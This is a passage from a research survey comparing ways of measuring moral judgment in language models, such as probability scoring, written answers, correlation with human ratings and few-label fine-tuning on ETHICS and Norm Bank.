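This shows that letter probabilities can fail to bring out even simple knowledge, so base models may still know roughly how common births are. It also fits GPT-3's near-chance score on the lettered moral scenarios in MMLU. The same problem affects moral dilemmas. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to shift models' responses, and concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgments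 did not hold up.

Yes-or-no questions don't use answer letters, but models can still favor one answer by default. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found strong preferences for "yes" in some current instruction-tuned and reasoning models and for "no" in others. Researchers can often correct for these preferences by measuring the model's answer to an input with no content.

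### When probabilities and written answers disagree

For grammar and everyday plausibility, probabilities often reveal knowledge that prompted answers miss. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) compared two ways of testing whether a model has learned, for example, that "The keys to the cabinet" should continue with "are". They measured the probabilities of "is" and "are" directly after those words, and they also quoted the words in a prompt and asked which word should come next. Across their tasks, the direct measurement nearly always did at least as well. They conclude that failure on a prompt isn't conclusive evidence that a model lacks the knowledge, because answering also requires interpreting the question and reporting the result.

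The lesson applies only partly to morality. In tests of grammar, the probability of a sentence is itself the evidence. But "The clerk stole the money" may be more probable than "The clerk returned the money" without being any more morally acceptable, so a moral test has to include a word that expresses judgment. It is also unclear whether Hu and Levy tested a true base model. They describe text-curie-001 as a language model at its core, but its name follows the pattern of OpenAI's instruction-tuned series, and their other five models had all been fine-tuned.

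The probabilities can mislead in the other direction with chat models. Wang and colleagues asked six instruction-tuned models 414 opinion questions and compared the most likely option letter at the first token with the answer the model then wrote. The two differed in up to 66% of cases for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. A chat model may begin with "Sure" or refuse to answer, so the option letters share only the small probability that is left. The mismatch was around 13% for the 70-billion-parameter version, but refusals did not account for all of it.

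A sample answer in the prompt could make the two methods disagree more. When the template showed "C" as its example answer, the first-token method chose "C" about 85% of the time for the largest Llama 2 chat model, although the model's written answers were more evenly spread. Few-shot prompts to base models carry a similar risk, because the mix of verdicts in the solved examples can bias the next verdict.

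The two methods sometimes agree. In *MORABLES* (2025), by Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues, models choose the moral of a fable from five lettered options, and reading the letter probabilities gave results equivalent to reading the letter the model wrote. The prompt asked for just the letter, which left little room for the answers to differ. Political surveys have shown larger differences. *Survey Response Generation* (2025), by Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, compared eight ways of getting answers from instruction-tuned and reasoning models. It measured agreement across different option orders and labels on a scale where 1 is perfect. In models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, agreement was 0.27 for first-token probabilities and 0.74 when the model had to write one of the permitted answers.

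### Both methods on the same moral questions

Studies that use both methods on the same moral items have mostly tested post-trained models. Ramezani and Xu tested how well text-davinci-002, a post-trained model they call GPT-3, matched average answers to moral questions in international surveys. Log-probabilities correlated slightly better with the World Values Survey (0.41) than sampled multiple-choice answers did (0.35), but on a Pew survey the sampled answers correlated better (0.66 versus 0.50). They tested their base models, three sizes of GPT-2, only with log-probabilities.

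*EvalMORAAL* (Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri, 2025) reports a more one-sided result. For all 20 of its post-trained models, written ratings followed the same two surveys more closely than log-probabilities did, with average gains in correlation of 0.10 and 0.17. But the models wrote a short chain of reasoning before each rating, and the team averaged five attempts, so the reasoning could explain the advantage just as well as the scoring method could. The study also reports log-probability scores for closed models such as GPT-4o, while *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) used written ratings for that model because OpenAI's interface did not provide the log-probabilities it needed. It isn't clear how comparable the scores for closed models are.

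The closest thing to a comparison of the two methods on a base model is still the test of GPT-3 on Norm Bank. The Delphi team scored GPT-3's labels and written verdicts by different standards, so the results don't show which method extracts more moral knowledge. Reblitz-Richardson's more recent study includes the base versions of Olmo 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, but it measures their judgments only by letter probabilities, averaged over eight option orders. Testing current base models with both methods, on the same moral scenarios and against the same labels, would be informative and take few resources.

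### Choosing a method, and comparing base with chat models

Log-probability scoring is usually the better way to find out what a base model predicts people would say about an act. It works best with a prompt that makes a verdict likely, several words for each verdict, and pairs of scenarios that differ in one morally relevant detail. Generated text is better evidence of what people will encounter when they use a model, and it is the only way to study how a model reasons toward a verdict. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model refused every moral scenarios question that Wang and colleagues gave it. Its score of zero on written answers describes its behaviour accurately but is almost no evidence of whether it could tell right from wrong.

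Comparing a base model with its chat version is harder, because a format that suits one can handicap the other. Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024), in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, show how much this matters with pairs such as "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". The two versions of Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model, picked out the more plausible sentence with these accuracies:

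| Method | Base | Instruction-tuned | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of each sentence | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Choose sentence 1 or 2 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Rate each from 1 to 7 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Is this sentence plausible, yes or no | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.25 |

Instruction tuning lowered the model's measured knowledge of the world when tested by sentence probability, but raised it when tested with any of the prompts. Tuning probably changed how well the model answers questions more than it changed what the model knows.

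Moral tests can go wrong in the same way. Reblitz-Richardson measures the gap between the option a model judges right for someone else and the option it picks when the prompt puts it in that person's place. Base models have to answer in plain text. When chat models were also given plain text, without the formatting that normally marks a user's turn, the gap in scenarios with nothing at stake reversed direction for both of the Allen Institute for AI's post-training recipes (Olmo 3 and Tulu 3), but not for Meta's Llama 3.1. Using the same format for every model therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison.

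Researchers can guard against this by testing each model in both the shared format and the format that suits it best. If a chat model outperforms its base version only on chat-style questions, post-training may have taught it how to answer such questions without teaching it anything new about right and wrong.

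## Agreement with human ratings, scenario by scenario

Labels such as "wrong" and "not wrong" don't show how wrong an act is. People think murder is worse than lying, and psychologists measure such differences by asking people to rate scenarios on a scale. Researchers can then get a model's ratings of the same scenarios, either from written answers or from probabilities, and see how closely the model's ratings follow the human averages.

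The best-known result is a correlation of 0.95 with human ratings, but it comes from a post-trained model. Results for base models are weaker and much less consistent, partly because small changes in the measurement can reverse them.

### Correlation, error and the noise ceiling

The usual measure is the Pearson correlation. If scenario *i* has an average human rating *h* and a model rating *m*, and H and M are the averages of each over all scenarios, then

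r = Σ (h − H)(m − M) / √[Σ (h − H)² × Σ (m − M)²]

A value of 1 means the model's ratings rise and fall in exact proportion to the human ones, and 0 means there is no linear relationship. Mean absolute error, the average of |h − m|, measures how far apart the ratings are.

A high correlation doesn't guarantee a small average error. Suppose that, on a scale from −4 to 4, people give −2 to a customer who keeps extra change, 0 to one who never notices it and 2 to one who returns it. A model that answers −4, 0 and 4 correlates perfectly with these ratings but is off by 1.3 points on average.

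Noise in the human ratings limits the correlation that any model can reach. An observed average is the true average, which a very large group of similar people would give, plus some random error. The reliability of the averages is the share of their variance that comes from true differences between scenarios. A model that predicted every true average exactly would still have an expected correlation of only

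highest r = √reliability

With a reliability of 0.90, the ceiling is about 0.95. Randomness in the model's own ratings lowers the correlation further.

The ceiling rises with the number of raters and with the differences between scenarios. *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) averaged 41 ratings per sentence on a scale from −10 to 10. Donating a kidney to a stranger scored 9.05 (standard error 0.27), and selling counterfeit cancer medication scored −8.14 (standard error 0.60). When scenarios differ this much, noise has little effect and the ceiling is close to 1. It would be much lower for a set of similar minor offences.

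### A correlation of 0.95, from a post-trained model

In *Can AI language models replace human participants?*, Dillion, Tandon and colleagues (2023) collected moral scenarios from five published psychology papers, ranging from yelling at a server and stealing a parking space to saving someone from being hit by a car. The model's ratings of 464 scenarios correlated with the average human ratings at 0.95. For one of the five datasets, the team compared the model's ratings with those of men, women and different age groups separately, and every correlation was above 0.93.

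The model was text-davinci-003, one of OpenAI's post-trained models, so the result can't tell us how much of the agreement was there before post-training.

According to *How are those AI participants doing anyway*, each prompt also included four rated examples, drawn at random from sixteen the team had set aside. To check for memorisation, the team gave the model the beginning of a scenario and compared its continuation with the published text. The continuations differed, which is evidence against word-for-word recall, but the model could still have trained on close paraphrases or on discussions of the same studies.

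Dillion and colleagues call their finding "just one anecdote" and suggest that moral ratings may be easy to predict because many depend on a few features that are obvious from the text, such as whether somebody acted intentionally, caused damage or hurt a vulnerable victim. The model did worse when intuitions conflicted. People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but the model did not, and it judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did.

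### GPT-2 and the judgments of English speakers

The closest equivalent for a base model comes from Ramezani and Xu, who tested three sizes of GPT-2. They used 100 short items, such as "You should not kill people", rated by 234 English speakers, about half of them from North America and Europe. Scores based on log-probabilities correlated with these ratings at 0.80 for the smallest GPT-2, 0.79 for the medium and 0.76 for the large. The post-trained text-davinci-002 reached 0.85.

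A correlation of 0.80 from a base model with only 117 million parameters is good evidence that predicting text is enough to learn a rough ordering of acts from bad to good. It is weaker evidence that the model understands situations, because the items are short and most of the information may be in a single word like "kill". A model could do well by tracking how pleasant or unpleasant the words are.

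The same models did much worse on contentious topics. Ramezani and Xu also used the World Values Survey, in which people in 55 countries rated how justifiable they find 19 things, including divorce and cheating on taxes. They also used a Pew survey covering eight topics in 40 countries. Each data point is a country's average view of one topic. When the prompts did not name a country, GPT-2's correlations ranged from 0.18 to 0.23 for the World Values Survey and from −0.07 to 0.16 for Pew.

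Ramezani and Xu attribute the drop to English and Western training text and to the more divisive topics. The design also contributes, because when the prompt doesn't name a country, a model gives divorce the same score for every country and can't match any differences between them.

### Moral attitudes by country

Naming the country in the prompt improved the large GPT-2's correlation with Pew but not with the World Values Survey. With prompts of the form "In [country] getting a divorce is…", the correlation was 0.47 with Pew and 0.21 with the World Values Survey, the latter about the same as before. When Ramezani and Xu changed the template to "People in [country] believe…", these figures fell to 0.19 and −0.07. The second template is arguably the clearer request for a country's opinion, so knowledge of national attitudes should not disappear when a prompt uses it.

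Later studies have not reproduced the better figures. Papadopoulou, Mohammadi and Bagheri (2024), in *Large Language Models as Mirrors of Societal Moral Standards*, used the first template and found correlations of −0.03 and −0.23 for the same large GPT-2. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* reports 0.01 and −0.26. The correlation depended heavily on the choice of answer words. For the smallest GPT-2 on the World Values Survey, Papadopoulou and colleagues found −0.39 with "always justifiable" and "never justifiable", but 0.14 with "ethically right" and "ethically wrong".

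*Exploring Cultural Variations* reports negative correlations with human ratings even for a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, at −0.33 on the World Values Survey and −0.60 on Pew. A model with no information about the topics should score near zero, so a correlation of −0.60 suggests that the measurement reflects something systematic other than moral attitudes, perhaps how often certain words follow certain topics.

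Results for a post-trained model support this suspicion. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.3 scored 0.04 on the World Values Survey in that study. *EvalMORAAL* (Mohammadi and colleagues) reports 0.66 for the same model on the same survey. It also used log-probabilities, but with a partly different set of word pairs. Since two similar procedures gave such different scores for one model, a low score from either is poor evidence that a base model lacks the knowledge.

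A smaller problem with the survey data is that Papadopoulou and colleagues replaced missing answers with zero before averaging each country's responses. Meijer, Mohammadi and Bagheri (2024) did the same in *LLMs as mirrors of societal moral standards*, and argue that zeros keep missing answers from influencing the averages. But the original scale runs from 1 to 10, so a zero counts as stronger disapproval than "never justifiable". The effect is probably modest unless many people in a country declined to answer.

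GPT-2's scores may partly reflect which topics divide countries, even if they are often wrong about particular countries. Ramezani and Xu measured how much the models' scores for each topic varied from country to country. On the World Values Survey, this variation correlated with the variation in survey responses at 0.58 for the small GPT-2 and 0.73 for the medium one. Neither result held on the Pew survey. Meijer and colleagues tested a wider group of models on similar questions and found variable and generally low performance.

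The small GPT-2 also rated bribery and political violence as more acceptable than survey respondents did in countries that are not both rich and Western, and divorce and homosexuality as less acceptable than respondents did in rich Western countries. Ramezani and Xu point out that English text about a country may come from outsiders, so a model can learn what English speakers say about a place instead of what its residents think. The regional gap remains after post-training. The post-trained models in *EvalMORAAL* averaged 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for others.

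### Multilingual encoders

If English text gives a distorted picture of other countries, models trained on many languages might do better. In *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2023) tested encoders in English, Arabic, Czech, German and Chinese. They scored each statement by its position along a moral direction in the encoder's activations and compared the scores with ratings from an earlier online study.

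The team averaged the token activations of the unmodified multilingual encoder XLM-R to represent whole sentences. The correlations ranged from −0.30 in English to 0.10 in Chinese. The team then trained the model to represent sentences better, using pairs of sentences labelled for whether one follows from or contradicts the other. The correlations rose to between 0.74 in Czech and 0.86 in English and Chinese.

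The sentence pairs had no moral labels, so this training probably didn't teach the encoder which acts are wrong. More likely, it made information already in the encoder easier to extract. Still, the encoder whose scores agreed with human ratings had been trained further after pretraining.

High agreement in five languages isn't evidence that the models know about five cultures, because Hämmerl and colleagues translated the same statements into each language and compared all the scores with the same set of human ratings. On a questionnaire about moral foundations, for which separate national data exist, none of the models matched the average pattern of responses in any country. The researchers also had to remove words like "not" from some questions because the models handled negation badly.

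Film subtitles showed how much the scores depended on individual words. The English part of XLM-R gave "They're dying to meet you" a negative score and "Traitors ... like you!" a strongly positive one. It also scored the German "Pures Gift", which means "pure poison", as good, probably because "Gift" looks like the English word for a present.

### Thirty scenarios with a few words changed

In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) tested whether models still agree with people when a scenario's meaning changes but most of its words stay the same. They wrote a second version of 30 scenarios that Dillion and colleagues had used. For example, they changed "shame" to "shave" in "Person X cut the beard off of a local elder to shame him".

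After attention checks, 374 people in the United States rated either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4, extremely unethical, to 4, extremely ethical. The models received the same instructions, including a warning that strange wording was not an error, along with some rated examples. Each model rated every scenario ten times.

One original scenario describes a person who always pays off debts before buying things for themselves. In the reworded version, the person pays off debts before buying food for their children. People's average rating fell by 2.88 points, from 2.56 for the original to −0.32 for the reworded version, while GPT-4o-mini's rating rose by 0.11, from 3.70 to 3.81.

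The results over all 30 pairs were as follows:

| Rater | Correlation with people, original | Correlation with people, reworded | Correlation between own ratings of the two versions | Average shift in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 0.54 | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1 70b | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.18 |
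| CENTAUR | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 1.25 |

CENTAUR is a version of Llama-3.1 70b fine-tuned on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments. That training made almost no difference here.

A model could reach a correlation of about 0.5 on the reworded scenarios even if the rewording had no effect on its ratings. People's ratings of the two versions correlated at 0.54, so a model that gave each reworded scenario the human rating of the original would score 0.54. The two GPT models did no better than that, and Llama did only slightly better.

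Noise in the human ratings doesn't explain the drop. Nearly 190 people rated each version, so noise would still allow a correlation of about 0.99 on the reworded scenarios. The human averages were less spread out on the reworded scenarios than on the originals, with a standard deviation of 1.3 instead of 2.9, which makes the correlation more sensitive to errors of a given size. But GPT-4o-mini's mean absolute error, calculated from the published averages, also rose from 0.9 points to 2.8.

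The test has weaknesses. Only about a quarter of the human averages changed sign, and many of the others moved toward zero because the new sentence described something odd or harmless. Some participants may also have misread the new sentences as saying what they expected. Helping a man in a wheelchair *into* a busy intersection still got an average of 1.76, although the ratings varied much more than those for helping him across. Some of the disagreement could also reflect different values instead of careless reading. GPT-4o-mini's rating for setting traps stayed negative when the victims changed from stray cats to rats, but it rose by more than two points, so the model did detect the change.

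### What a high correlation can hide

The original 30 scenarios were an easy test of agreement. Every human average was at least 1.96 points from zero, so no act was close to neutral. A rule that gave all the good acts one score and all the bad acts another would correlate with the human averages at 0.99, as high as the best models. The full set of 464 scenarios contains a wider range of acts, so the rule should do worse there, but much of a model's correlation with the human averages can still come from separating good acts from bad ones without ranking the acts within either group.

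A model's ratings can also be too extreme. GPT-4o-mini placed 29 of the 30 original scenarios further from zero than people did. This doesn't in itself lower the correlation, but it would matter to anyone who wanted to know how bad people think an offence is.

A high overall figure can also hide failures on particular kinds of cases. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026), which includes post-trained models, compares human answers with models' predictions of whether people would report someone. The overall Pearson correlation was above 0.74, but it was around −0.54 for scenarios about care.

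Moral ratings may also draw on a more general sense of good and bad. Cho and colleagues found that moral ratings by the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B correlated with human ratings at 0.97. But when they asked the same model to rate grammar, it gave −3.77 to the grammatical sentence "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult". The high correlation therefore did not show that the model distinguished moral badness from other kinds.

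A model can match people's average rating without matching how much their ratings vary. On the reworded debt scenario, people's ratings had a standard deviation of 2.34, while GPT-4o-mini's ten answers had one of 0.06. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the ten answers came from one model rather than ten people, but someone who saw only those answers couldn't tell that people disagree about the case. Dillion and colleagues accept this limitation and say that a language model can stand in for only a single participant.

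Dillion and colleagues expect models to be most accurate about English speakers in the West. Citing work on opinion surveys, they add that GPT models lean toward the views of liberal, richer and highly educated people, while some base models are closer to moderates, people on lower incomes, and Protestants or Catholics. Post-training may therefore change which people a model agrees with. A base model could score lower than its chat version against one group of raters and higher against another, even if both had learned the same amount about morality.

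### Whether the rewording result applies to base models

The ratings from GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini, both post-trained models, changed least in response to the rewording. The earlier study used text-davinci-003, not GPT-3.5-Turbo as Schröder and colleagues state. They call Llama-3.1 70b the foundation model behind CENTAUR but don't specify whether they used the base or the instruction-tuned version. If they used the base version, the only base model in the test agreed best with people on the reworded scenarios; otherwise, the test included no base model.

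Schröder and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that we should expect the same failure in any language model, because training on text lets a model generalise to similar strings of words but not necessarily to similar meanings. Their argument should apply to base models at least as much as to chat models. But it is too strong as a general rule, because two nearly identical sentences often have very different continuations, and pretraining penalises a model that misses the difference. The argument is most convincing for sentences that hardly ever occur, such as one about closing an elevator door before "an elderly mosquito" can get in.

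Older pretrained models show a similar weakness. GPT-3 had trouble with changes of context in the Delphi team's tests, and the multilingual encoders reacted to single words. GPT-2 would probably fail the rewording test. Base models from 2025 and 2026 have trained on far more text and may do much better. Current chat models may also do much better, since GPT-4o-mini is weak by today's standards.

Scoring the 60 sentences with a current base model would take little compute and would show whether its score shifts most on the pairs where people's ratings shift most. Agreement on the original sentences alone would add little, since a rule with only two possible scores already reaches 0.99.

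## Classifiers trained on few moral labels

Researchers can also fine-tune a model on scenarios that people have labelled "wrong" or "not wrong" and then test it on new ones. A high score alone is weak evidence of what the model learned in pretraining, because it may have learned from the labels instead. But if a classifier judges most new scenarios correctly after training on only 100 examples, most of what it uses must have come from somewhere other than the labels.

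### What 100 labels can teach

A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit of information, so 100 labels carry at most 100 bits, about as much as twelve characters of plain text. That is too little to define wrongdoing for a reader who knows nothing about promises, property or pain, but enough to name the concept for a reader who already has it.

A standard result in learning theory puts numbers on this. Suppose a learner starts with K candidate rules for sorting scenarios, one of which is always right, and discards every rule that conflicts with a label. To have a probability of at least 1 − δ that all the surviving rules have error rates of at most ε, it is enough to have

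number of labels = [ln K + ln(1/δ)] / ε

For an error rate of 10% and a probability of 95%, the formula gives about 100 labels for 1,000 candidate rules. A learner that had to decide separately whether each of 1,000 verbs describes good or bad conduct would start with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidate rules, for which the formula gives about 7,000 labels. A neural network doesn't choose from an explicit list of rules, but pretraining has much the same effect as shortening the list, because it makes some ways of sorting scenarios far easier to learn than others.

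We can't tell from this which rules are on the shortened list. "Wrong" and "unpleasant" may both be on it. A label helps to separate the two only if its scenario is wrong but pleasant, or unpleasant but morally fine. If the two rules agree on 90 of 100 training scenarios, only the other ten labels help.

### Learning curves and their controls

A learning curve plots accuracy on new scenarios against the number of training labels. It starts near chance, climbs, and flattens out as it approaches the limits of the model or the labels. Pretraining's contribution is easiest to see at the left of the curve, where a network has trained on only tens or hundreds of labels. With enough labels, a network that started with random weights may partly catch up to a pretrained one.

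That untrained network is the most important control, since it has the same architecture and is trained on the same labels but has no pretraining. Another control is word averaging, which represents each scenario by the average of its word vectors (lists of numbers that encode how words are used). It ignores word order, so its score shows how well a classifier can do from vocabulary alone. Researchers can also shuffle the labels before training. Accuracy on correctly labelled test items should then fall to chance, and if it doesn't, information about the test has probably leaked into the training.

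*UNICORN on RAINBOW* (Lourie, Le Bras and colleagues, 2021) compares two methods using a "cost equivalent curve", which shows how many labels one method needs to match the accuracy of a baseline trained on a given number of labels. On a set of commonsense questions, a model that had also trained on six related datasets needed about 5,000 labels to match a baseline with about 10,000. None of the paper's datasets is about morality, but the same kind of curve for a pretrained and an untrained network would show how many fewer moral labels the pretrained one needs.

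### Fine-tuning on about 14,000 ETHICS labels

Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned four encoders on each part of ETHICS. For commonsense morality, the training set had 13,910 examples. Accuracy, in per cent, was as follows:

| Model | Test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Word averaging | 62.9 | 44.0 |
| BERT-base | 86.5 | 48.7 |
| BERT-large | 88.5 | 51.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 90.4 | 63.4 |
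| ALBERT-xxlarge | 85.1 | 59.0 |

These scores are somewhat optimistic because the team tried eight combinations of training settings for each encoder, compared them on the normal test set, and reported the best result. The only control, word averaging, also had some pretraining, since its word vectors came from 840 billion tokens of text.

Still, one comparison in the table isolates pretraining fairly well. RoBERTa-large has the same architecture as BERT-large but was trained on roughly ten times as much text. With the same moral labels, it did 2 points better on the normal test and 12 points better on the hard test. On justice, it scored 56.7%, compared with BERT-large's 32.7%. The moral labels can't explain the gain, but the amount of text may not explain all of it either, because RoBERTa's developers also changed some details of the training procedure.

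### What the hard test implies about shortcuts

BERT-base fell by 38 points on the hard test, to slightly below chance. Some of this fall was inevitable, because the filter that chose the hard items used two similar encoders. Mislabelled items would also look difficult, and Hendrycks and colleagues describe an extra round of label checking only for the normal test.

The word-averaging score is better evidence of shortcuts. That model played no part in choosing the hard items, yet its score fell from 62.9% to 44.0%. Mislabelling alone is not a credible explanation after the agreement checks, because nearly three-quarters of the hard items would need to have the wrong label. More likely, words that usually indicate wrongdoing suggest the wrong label in many of these items. Since the encoders in the filter made mistakes on the same items, they probably relied on some of the same words.

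Individual errors fit this explanation. BERT-base gave "I kicked my dog" a 99.7% probability of being clearly wrong. But when a narrator "advised" a woman to get sterilised "to improve the gene pool", the probability was only 37%, and it rose to 63% when the narrator "commanded" her. The difference between advice and a command matters morally, but the advice should not be classed as acceptable. In a similar sentence, changing a name from Lauren to Ruth, which has no moral relevance, lowered the probability from 55% to 46%.

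RoBERTa-large's score of 63.4% suggests that encoders learn more than shortcuts. It did clearly better than chance on the hard items, even though a smaller version of RoBERTa was one of the models used to select them, which put RoBERTa-large at a disadvantage.

### One hundred labels for each part of ETHICS

The Delphi team ran a much stricter test of label efficiency. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, fine-tuned T5-11B, an 11-billion-parameter Google model pretrained mainly to fill gaps in text, on 100 examples from each part of ETHICS. The table sets its scores on the test and hard test beside those of two encoders that Hendrycks and colleagues trained on the full sets of roughly 14,000 to 28,000 examples:

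| Domain | T5-11B, 100 labels | BERT-large, all labels | ALBERT-xxlarge, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | 69.9 / 55.4 | 88.5 / 51.1 | 85.1 / 59.0 |
| Utilitarianism | 82.8 / 70.4 | 74.6 / 49.1 | 81.9 / 67.4 |
| Justice | 33.9 / 21.1 | 32.7 / 11.3 | 59.9 / 38.2 |
| Deontology | 16.9 / 11.0 | 44.2 / 13.6 | 64.1 / 37.2 |
| Virtue | 1.6 / 0.8 | 40.6 / 13.5 | 64.1 / 37.8 |

On utilitarianism, T5-11B did slightly better than ALBERT-xxlarge with less than 1% of the labels. On justice, it matched BERT-large with about 1/200 of the labels. On commonsense, it scored 7 points higher than word averaging trained on all 13,910 labels. T5-11B is much larger than the encoders, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of size and pretraining text. Either way, 100 labels are far too few to have taught the model what it needed for these scores.

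The results for duty and virtue were much worse. T5-11B's virtue score was well below the 8.2% expected from guessing, perhaps because it nearly always answered that a trait did not fit. Giving that answer for every trait is right four times in five but never gets a whole group right. A hundred labels were apparently too few to train it to do otherwise.

UNICORN, the version of T5-11B that Lourie and colleagues trained further on ordinary commonsense questions, scored 47.6% on justice after the same 100 labels, compared with 33.9% for T5-11B. The extra training presumably added either knowledge of everyday life or practice at answering questions, neither of which is specifically moral. Delphi scored 81.0% on commonsense morality, but it had already trained on the short scenarios from that part of ETHICS, so its score reflects more than 100 labels.

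T5-11B was also pretrained on more than text prediction. Lourie and colleagues point out that its developers mixed in two collections of labelled tasks, GLUE and SuperGLUE. GLUE includes sentences from film reviews labelled as positive or negative. These labels could matter most for utilitarianism, which in ETHICS is a test of pleasantness and was the domain where T5-11B did best relative to the fully trained encoders.

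### From 1,700 labels to 1.7 million

In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) also trained the smaller T5-large on different amounts of Norm Bank data. Its accuracy was 86.9% with 0.1% of the training data (at most about 1,700 judgments) and 93.2% with all of it. A thousand times as much data cut the error rate by only about half, from 13.1% to 6.8%.

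The curve is therefore nearly flat over the range measured, and most of the improvement in performance must have happened before 1,700 labels. We would expect this if the model had learned much of what it needed during pretraining. But without an untrained network for comparison, we can't tell how much of the improvement 1,700 labels could produce without pretraining. Many entries in Norm Bank also share stock phrases, which would help any classifier.

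The kind of label also mattered. Trained only on simple situations, such as "ignoring", the model reached 87.1%. Trained on a set one-seventh the size that also included situations with context, such as "ignoring a phone call from my friend during the working hours", it reached 89.7%. The simple situations made up about 7% of the training data, or nearly 120,000 judgments, yet training on them gave only a slightly better result than training on the 1,700 judgments drawn at random. The model apparently gained little from tens of thousands more verdicts on bare actions and still needed labels that showed how context changes a verdict. GPT-3 also struggled with context when prompted.

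### Small training sets for safety classifiers

*Towards Agile Text Classifiers for Everyone*, by Mozes, Hoffmann and colleagues (2023), reports learning curves between 10 and 2,000 labels for a related task, recognising offensive messages. They used prompt-tuning, which trains only a few vectors placed in front of the text and leaves the model's weights unchanged. With PaLM 62B, a Google base model, they trained ten such vectors, or 81,920 numbers in all. Because the model doesn't change, the classifier has to work with distinctions that the pretrained network can already make.

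On one dataset, PaLM with 80 labels did better than a BERT model fine-tuned on 24,000. Crowdworkers wrote the offensive messages in that dataset to get past an existing classifier, so a list of swear words would have caught few of them. The 11-billion-parameter T5 XXL needed about 500 labels to beat the same BERT model. The team averaged three runs with different random samples and used up to 500 other labelled examples to choose among 20 saved versions of each classifier. That choice adds at most log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits, so it barely affects the argument about information, but the method used more than 80 labels in total.

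Training on a handful of labels has worked much less well for judging whether acts are wrong than for detecting offensive messages. In *Improving Few-shot Generalization of Safety Classifiers via Data Augmented Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Balashankar, Ma and colleagues (2023) divided Social Chemistry, the main source of Norm Bank, by moral foundation. They fine-tuned PaLM 62B on four foundations to rate actions from very bad to very good, then gave it five examples from the fifth.

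Five examples hardly helped. When care was the missing foundation, PaLM's F1 score, which combines how many cases it finds with how often the cases it flags are correct, was 31.0 out of 100 without any examples. With five, it stayed between 31.1 and 32.1 for every method tested. Adding 100 labelled examples from the other foundations, chosen for their similarity to the five, raised it to about 38, whereas 100 random ones left it at 31.5. This suggests that knowledge about four foundations didn't transfer automatically to the fifth. It doesn't show that PaLM lacked the relevant concepts, because five labels carry at most 11.6 bits of information, even with five possible ratings each.

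### How much results vary between training runs

Fine-tuning the same encoder on the same labels can produce either a good classifier or a useless one. Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, trained encoders on commonsense morality from ETHICS, sometimes together with brain scans of people judging moral scenarios. The scans did not improve accuracy. The runs that used only ETHICS gave these results, in per cent:

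| Encoder | Runs | Mean, test | Best, test | Mean, hard test | Best, hard test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 7 | 58.3 | 71.7 | 52.3 | 55.4 |
| BERT-large | 16 | 59.2 | 79.3 | 52.5 | 58.8 |
| RoBERTa-large | 18 | 79.0 | 91.8 | 65.7 | 74.1 |
| DeBERTa-v2-xlarge | 3 | 64.1 | 92.3 | 59.5 | 78.8 |

Four more RoBERTa-large runs that included brain data averaged 80.6%, and the best scored 91.4%. The mean is far below the best score because some runs ended near 50%. The 18 RoBERTa-large runs trained only on ETHICS averaged 79.0%, which would imply about five failures if every run had either worked, at about 91%, or failed completely, at about 50%.

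A failed run is poor evidence about pretraining, since the same pretrained weights led to 91.8% in another run. Somebody who trained BERT-large only once might easily have concluded that it had learned nothing about morality from text. Best scores can overstate what a model learned, because they depend partly on the number of runs. Even the mean depends on the procedure. BERT-large averaged 59.2% here but scored 88.5% in Hendrycks and colleagues' best run, while RoBERTa-large's mean on the hard test was higher than their best. The two studies' procedures must have differed in ways that affected the scores.

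With only 100 labels, scores also depend on which examples are chosen. Jiang and colleagues tested whether the differences between their models were statistically significant across test items, but this doesn't show how much the scores would change with a different set of 100 training examples. A small lead at 100 labels is therefore weak evidence that one model is better, though the large gaps between T5-11B and word averaging on some domains are harder to dismiss.

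### Moral concepts or correlated features

Fast learning could mean that the pretrained network already represents wrongness and that training only has to connect that representation to the answer. The learning curve would also be steep if the network represented something that usually accompanies wrongness, such as negative sentiment, and training connected that instead.

A test on hate speech shows that models with the same score can have learned different rules. Jiang and colleagues trained T5-11B, UNICORN and Delphi on 100 examples from the first round of a dataset whose later rounds used different kinds of text. All three models had F1 scores of 86 or 87 on new examples from the first round. On the third round, which people had adapted from real hateful posts, T5-11B scored 49.9, UNICORN 59.6 and Delphi 66.3. When T5-11B was trained on 100 examples from each of the four rounds, its third-round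 score was 74.7. T5-11B could evidently learn a rule that worked on both kinds of text, but it had not learned one from 100 labels from a single source.

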